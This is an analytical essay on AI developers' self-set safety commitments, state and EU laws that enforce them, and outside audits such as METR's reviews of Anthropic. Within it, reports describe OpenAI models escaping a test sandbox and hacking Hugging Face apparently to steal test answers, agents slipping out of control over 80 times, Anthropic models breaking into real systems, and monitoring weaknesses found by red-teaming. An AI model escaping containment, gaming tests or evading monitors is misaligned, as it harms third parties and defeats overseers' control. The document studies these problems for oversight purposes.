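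*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), describes how much the industry's own inspectors relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives soon left. Peer inspection can also fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid as far as a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the commission had missed the problem.

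Nuclear operators also had the advantage that most of them were regional monopolies in INPO's early years. In the game above, a company that cannot take its rival's customers gains only 1 by skipping the safeguard, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter it. AI developers lack this advantage because they continually compete for the same customers.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had full legal power to regulate Boeing but delegated much of its work to the company. The agency has long let manufacturers' engineers certify parts of aircraft on its behalf, and American aviation became very safe under that system. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed them. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

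The 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The House transportation committee investigated and published its final report in 2020. Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers representing the FAA inside Boeing knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

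Boeing did lose customers, and it paid billions of dollars in compensation. Market discipline worked in that sense, but only after the second crash.

The three cases fit King's conclusion that successful programs rely on outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks of compliance. INPO had both. Responsible Care at first faced public distrust but had little checking. Boeing was checked extensively, but by its own employees, and the FAA could put little pressure on the company because it didn't know what those employees knew. Three industries are too few to isolate a cause, though, and they differ in many ways besides their inspections.

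### Anthropic's promise to pause

With its original policy, Anthropic tried to escape the competition problem by promise alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry, and said it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own.

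The main reason Anthropic gave is close to the two-company game. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

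Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but those results were also unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company had hoped to use clear results to persuade governments and rivals to act, but it now found Washington more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards it expected to need might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report that concluded that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

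The competition argument is serious, because a pause by one company could leave the world no safer if its rivals used the time to overtake it. But the argument from impossibility supports keeping the promise to pause. Under the old policy, a company that could not build the necessary safeguard was supposed to stop, and that was the purpose of the promise. Anthropic also gave up the promise before finding out what would happen if it kept it. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses and reckless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

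A company that expects to break one of its rules can fairly argue that it should change the rule first. Anthropic said that it could have made its future safeguards easy to comply with, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's intent. Openly loosening the policy is better than that. Even so, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments, and asks why any other developer should now make one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the resulting cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and give every company more reason to loosen its commitments again.

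### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic did not drop every promise to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained that risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. ("Highly capable" means, for now, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.)

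These strategies make sense in the game because a company that cooperates only with cooperators is harder to exploit. But they don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, but it does promise to maintain its existing protections against known biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

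Anthropic can justify a risky model by comparing it with other companies' models. If it relies heavily on this comparison, it must describe the competition and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to help govern the company. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it confirms that circumstances have changed, announces the adjustment publicly, and judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

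Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. If two models could each help someone make the same weapon, each developer could truthfully say that withdrawing its model would hardly reduce the danger, and both models would stay on sale. OpenAI's conditions limit this somewhat, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

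### The Center for AI Safety's statement

Critics publicly attacked Anthropic over its policy change on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the center cited Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause and accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

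The signatories included campaigners who want to pause AI and accelerationists who want it built as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Such a mixed group is unlikely to share one faction's bias, although a few signatories have founded other AI companies. But its members would presumably disagree about what a safe company should do instead.

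The word "weakened" fairly describes what happened to the pause, but "quietly" does not, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons on the day the change took effect. The statement also doesn't establish that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. Max Tegmark, who signed it, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available alternative and still not be good enough.

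Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. After Coxon's resignation in September, a spokesperson had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion, the largest amount in history. Investors may have discounted the statement, or may have seen racing to build self-improving AI as a good reason to buy.

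### Telling revision from erosion

An outsider can judge whether a revised rule erodes a commitment by first asking whether it would still stop the company in the situations the old rule covered. Anthropic's new policy would no longer do so when a careless rival is close behind, so the change erodes the commitment, even if the company was right to make it.

Outsiders should also be able to check a developer's reason for loosening a standard. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters because they stopped too many harmless requests, which a company can count. The case for dropping the pause is harder to check because it rests on a forecast of what rivals would do. Anthropic did give its reasons, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind when they loosened their frameworks.

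The timing of a change to a standard can also suggest why a developer made it, though it is easy to read too much into it. In May 2025, the month it first applied one of its security standards to a model, Anthropic removed that standard's requirement to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it first applied to a model. Outsiders without access to the company's security assessments cannot tell which of these considerations mattered more.

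Changes to self-set standards are more suspicious when competitors all move in the same direction. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Competition for the same defence contracts would probably have led them to do this even if none had changed its mind about national security, though each may sincerely have done so.

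When a developer drops a safeguard, it could write down what would make it bring the safeguard back. Anthropic has partly done this. Its promise to delay applies again if its competitors can show that they have contained the risk, though Anthropic would decide whether their evidence was strong enough.

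## When the law holds a company to its own promises

Critics can shame a company that breaks a voluntary commitment, but nobody can fine it. California, New York and the European Union have changed that for the largest AI developers, while still letting them write many of the rules. Each developer publishes its own safety framework, and authorities can penalise it for breaking the framework or for making false statements about following it.

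*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains why a government might choose this hybrid. Rules written too early may lock in the wrong safeguards, but waiting leaves the public exposed, and the companies have much of the expertise. The law therefore lets companies design their own protections and has officials verify their claims.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics. The topics include its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model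 weights and the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

The act doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. A developer has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it does not have to hire any. The developer can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework only has to address catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so it would not have to cover an AI scribe that invents diagnoses.

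Developers report some things only to the state. They send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public can't request these reports, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

A large developer that breaks its framework, fails to report or makes a false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception doesn't excuse a company for breaking its framework, even if it sincerely misread its own rules. The act gives officials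 no right to test a model themselves, so they mostly have to verify a company's claims using documents the company provides.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version also requires developers to publish frameworks and uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

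New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. New York dropped an earlier plan for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has since passed a law that includes them. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will help enforce the RAISE Act and can write detailed rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Those rules could matter more than the fines if they specify what an adequate framework contains.

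### The European Union's code and its self-certified products

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves companies less freedom over what to promise. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. The act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model and normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model.

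OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it obeys the act. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power for only four months, which is too short to judge how it will use it.

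The AI Act treats products differently from general-purpose models. It classes some uses as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, and sets requirements for these systems on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Most makers certify their own compliance. The maker checks its own quality controls, compares its technical file with the requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the product as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the product.

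However, an outside body may have to check face recognition and other biometric systems, unless their makers have followed official standards in full. AI inside a product that already needs outside inspection, such as many medical devices, is checked as part of that inspection. For everyone else, the declaration makes the company legally responsible for its own verdict, and regulators can demand the file and fine the company afterwards. These duties were supposed to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing most of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Both the European Parliament and the member states backed those dates.

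### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without special safeguards required by the company's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" cybersecurity category. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework called for these safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

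OpenAI denied breaking any promise. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

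Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, it had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no definitive test, so it relied on stand-in tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. That is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove a breach, since a model can lead a benchmark without crossing OpenAI's threshold.

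The timing of the clarification is harder to defend. OpenAI could have amended its framework before the release and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it clarified the rule in the same document in which it reported having met it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 doesn't specify whether courts should treat a safety framework the same way, but it requires them to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

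In September the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, which should be easier to settle. OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, the same four that the EU code names. But according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the safety reports for its next three releases (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra) included no tiers.

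OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and called its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had published results, "the foundation" of how it manages serious risks. The Midas Project objected that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, one of the four dangers in the new one. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the results with each release, so OpenAI would still need to explain why it left them out.

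Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have brought a case over either set of allegations. In February his office would not say whether it was investigating. His public actions against OpenAI have mainly concerned a different incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them without the filters it applies to its public products, in a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models found a software flaw, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 actions, according to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and fourteen other states' attorneys general. OpenAI realised what had happened only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

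SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Most of the act's definitions of a critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack seems to have caused none of these. One definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A company could therefore lose control of its models for days and still reasonably argue that it didn't have to report the incident to the state.

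OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act on 21 August, a year after lobbying against it. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for a safeguard benefits if its rivals must pay for it too. Darren Kimura, who runs a firm that sells AI control systems, warned that the proposal could become a "moat" that keeps smaller competitors out, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway. His objection would be stronger if California lowered the $500 million threshold.

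Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, then broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

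An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the allegations. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although the state can also use the unfair competition law against a company that breaks other statutes.

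### The older law against deceptive claims

Officials could punish companies for some broken promises long before there were laws about frontier models. Consumer-protection laws generally forbid companies to mislead people about their products, including chatbots. A company's statement about its safety standards can count as misleading if it is false, even if no law required the company to publish it.

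Texas used its version of this law against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company access to their patients' data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general's office investigated and concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled with the state in September 2024.

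Under the settlement, Pieces paid no fine and does not have to reduce its errors. But if it advertises an error rate, it must explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to check the claim. A definition makes an error rate much more useful to a hospital manager, particularly when the seller decides which hallucinations are "severe". Pieces must also warn customers about known harmful uses of its products.

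The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case against IntelliVision, a California company that sold face-recognition software. IntelliVision claimed that its software had no racial or gender bias and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the training images came from about 100,000 people, and that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The company agreed to an order, again without a fine, that forbids it to make such claims without competent testing to support them.

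The FTC had an unusually good source of evidence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tests face-recognition software from many companies on the same images, and IntelliVision had submitted its software for testing. No comparable public test exists for most promises in a safety framework, such as a promise to monitor experiments closely.

Both cases were about specific claims that someone could check. A suit filed by the Florida Attorney General's Office in June 2026 is testing a broader claim. It accuses OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe" while ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence. Courts may find it harder to decide whether a chatbot is "safe" than whether a training set included a million faces.

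### When breaking a promise pays

In the game with two companies, a company paid the penalty whenever outsiders caught it. In reality, an official also has to bring a case and win. A company that cares only about money gains from breaking its promise if

saving > chance of detection × chance of enforcement × penalty.

A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, in about 53 minutes. If a promised safeguard would delay a new model by two weeks and reduce the company's revenue by 5% over that time, keeping the promise would cost about $19 million. If outsiders had a 50% chance of noticing a breach, and the attorney general then had a 20% chance of winning the maximum penalty, the expected fine for breaking the promise would be $100,000.

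| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty | Does skipping the safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| SB 53 before lawmakers cut the fine | $10 million | $1 million | Yes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $300 million | $30 million | No |

Only the maximum penalties are real figures, but the conclusion about SB 53 doesn't depend much on the other numbers. Even if detection and enforcement were certain, one $1 million fine would not offset a $19 million saving. How courts count violations could matter more. For instance, if a court treated every risk tier missing from OpenAI's three safety reports as a separate violation, there would be twelve violations and a maximum total fine of $12 million.

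Some broken promises are much easier to detect than others. Anyone who reads a safety report can notice a missing risk tier, but only insiders are likely to know that a company disconnected a monitoring system. SB 53 makes the second kind of breach somewhat easier to detect by protecting employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before passing the act.

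The formula also leaves out costs that may be much larger than the fine. A court order could stop a company from running certain experiments until it can contain them, which might delay its research by months. Bonta is seeking both an order and penalties against OpenAI. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, Johnson & Johnson ended up owing the state about $302 million.

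A public finding that a company broke the law could also drive away customers and staff, or help injured people sue. But reputation is an unreliable deterrent, as Anthropic's record share sale suggests. The formula leaves out the many managers who obey the law without calculating whether a breach would be profitable.

### The incentive to promise less

When promises are legally binding, companies have a reason to make fewer of them. A company can avoid almost all the legal risk of committing to delay a dangerous model by saying instead that it "may consider" a delay. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 leaves it "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are". Laws against deceptive claims create the same problem, because a company can avoid misleading anyone about an error rate by not publishing one.

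Companies can also keep their ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI did something similar with its Frontier Governance Framework. There are innocent reasons to separate the documents, since a legal filing and a research policy have different readers. But the separation also lets a company impress the public with one document while answering to the state for another, and outsiders may struggle to tell which promises are binding.

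It isn't clear that SB 53 has weakened any particular promise. xAI changed "would" to "may" before the act took effect. Less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it gave other reasons, and the competition it described would have existed without the act. The maximum fine of $1 million is too small to make a company keep a promise, and probably too small to make it give up one it values.

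A larger fine would strengthen both effects, so it works best alongside minimum requirements for what companies must promise. The EU combines the two, so signatories to its code cannot avoid the threat of a large fine by leaving loss of control out of their frameworks. California requires companies to address a list of topics but lets them decide how much to promise on each. Bonta and a state senator have since proposed a bill with stronger guardrails and "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The bill would make the state rely less on rules that companies write for themselves.

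## What outside reviewers are allowed to see

California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but someone has to discover the breach first. What outsiders can discover depends mostly on what the developer agrees to show them. Anyone can type questions into a chatbot, while a few invited reviewers have read internal reports, questioned staff and seen test results for unreleased models.

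### From black-box queries to staff interviews

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, a reviewer can only send a system inputs and see its outputs. With white-box access, the reviewer can also inspect and alter the model's internals, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as training data, documents and the company's own test results. In practice, a developer can grant access in smaller steps, and each step lets reviewers detect different false claims.

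| What the reviewer gets | A false claim it can expose | A false claim it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the public product | "Our chatbot refuses to help with weapons" | "The underlying model doesn't know how to" |
| A version without safeguards | "The underlying model doesn't know how to" | "It wasn't holding back during the test" |
| The model's written reasoning | "It didn't realise that this was a test" | "It wrote down everything that affected its answer" |
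| The weights | "Nobody could retrain it to do this" | "We monitor everyone who uses it" |
| Training data | "It never saw the test questions" | "Our filters are always on" |
| Documents and logs | "Our filters are always on" | "These are all the logs" |
| Staff interviews | "Everyone follows the written policy" | Anything that the staff themselves have wrong |

Black-box access is better for disproving a safety claim than for confirming one. A single recipe for nerve gas disproves the claim that a chatbot never provides one, but a thousand refusals don't prove it. If a system fails at random and a tester sees no failures in *n* attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Pieces Technologies, the company that Texas investigated, advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000. If that meant one note in 100,000, a hospital would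 have to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe hallucinations to confirm the claim from outputs alone. Even that would reveal little about failures that aren't random, such as those that occur only in response to a particular phrase.

A reviewer who has the model's weights can search for failures more efficiently. Software can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, then use those calculations to find inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. The reviewer can also retrain the model briefly on a forbidden task. If the model quickly becomes good at it, the model probably already had the ability and safety training had hidden it.

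But the weights show almost nothing about how the company behaves. Inspecting them would not have exposed Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters, and an outsider could hardly have counted the faces in IntelliVision's training data by testing its software.

Preparing records for an outside reviewer can reveal incidents that a company missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems because a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR, the company found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity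 incidents* (2026).

Interviews help a reviewer understand what the records mean, but employees can be wrong about their own company. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and most of its team judged that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but a reviewer who relied only on interviews might have greatly overestimated the company's progress.

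### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe both reading a company's summary and spending months checking its logs. To distinguish such reviews, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the company is, so a company could receive a very bad report from an audit at a high AAL.

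At AAL-1, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company, so their conclusions depend on the quality of that information. At AAL-2, they see more non-public material, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and look at risks across the whole company, including models it uses only internally. AAL-3 would require them to verify still more for themselves. At AAL-4, they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

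Suppose a developer claims to monitor all of its internal AI agents. An AAL-1 auditor might read a description of the monitoring and ask for examples. An AAL-2 auditor might compare the logs with what engineers say and look for agents missing from the logs. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the company wasn't running a second set of agents on computers it had never mentioned. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably at a large AI company, and Brundage and colleagues accept that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible today.

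The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends that frontier developers in general begin there, while those with the most advanced models should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models for developers and would probably get more work if companies took this advice. However, the proposal would make these organisations' weaker audits easier to recognise.

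The paper also recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions change. A developer can change a model, its filters or the software around it at any time, so an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of the report that Anthropic had published in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

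Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It said that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly, and that it expected little harm from the misalignment it knew about. It also thought it very unlikely that a model had severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that nobody had noticed. Finally, it argued that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent it in most of the situations considered.

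METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which included material Anthropic had removed from the public version. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". METR had more access in a 2025 pilot, when it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, so a reviewer's access doesn't always grow from one year to the next.

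The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they thought so mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

These conclusions are compatible. An inspector could agree that a car is unlikely to kill anyone because it can't go faster than walking pace, and still reject the maker's evidence that the brakes work. That agreement would stop being useful once the maker fitted a bigger engine. METR published its review on 20 October, about three months after the period it covered, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

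Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that the monitoring didn't cover all of its agents' work and that there were simple ways to disable it. It withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and training data. That is a sensible precaution, but it made the monitoring look stronger to the public than it did to the reviewers.

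METR had learned more about the monitoring earlier in the year by attacking it. One of its staff spent three weeks in February and March trying to get past the system and discovered several new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by reading even a complete risk report. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

METR had also given a split verdict in May, on Anthropic's February claim that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't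 do the research.

### What a public reader can check

Readers of METR's October review can follow its reasoning and compare it with Anthropic's public report, but they can't see the examples that changed the reviewers' minds. They have to trust that METR understood those examples and described them fairly.

METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), required much more trust from readers. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

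*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR could study between 12 August and 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and could ask researchers what the numbers meant. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025.

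Readers can check part of this. METR's main benchmark analysis gives an acceleration of about 1.9 times, but other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The public numbers therefore don't settle the question, and readers can't tell whether the hidden evidence justified choosing a figure near the middle of that range. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

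Access allowed METR to correct a misleading impression. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

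Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. She gives several reasons. Rival developers mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents. Outside scientists would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than AI companies' employees do from moving fast, so they might weigh safety and speed differently. Published evidence also lets people judge the reviewers, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one without anyone noticing.

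That last reason seems the strongest, because readers who see only a verdict can't easily tell whether the reviewer was careful. Cotra admits that full openness is impossible. When METR investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, it published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

### Reasons for limiting access

Developers don't want to give away trade secrets. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. If faster AI development is dangerous, this is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor.

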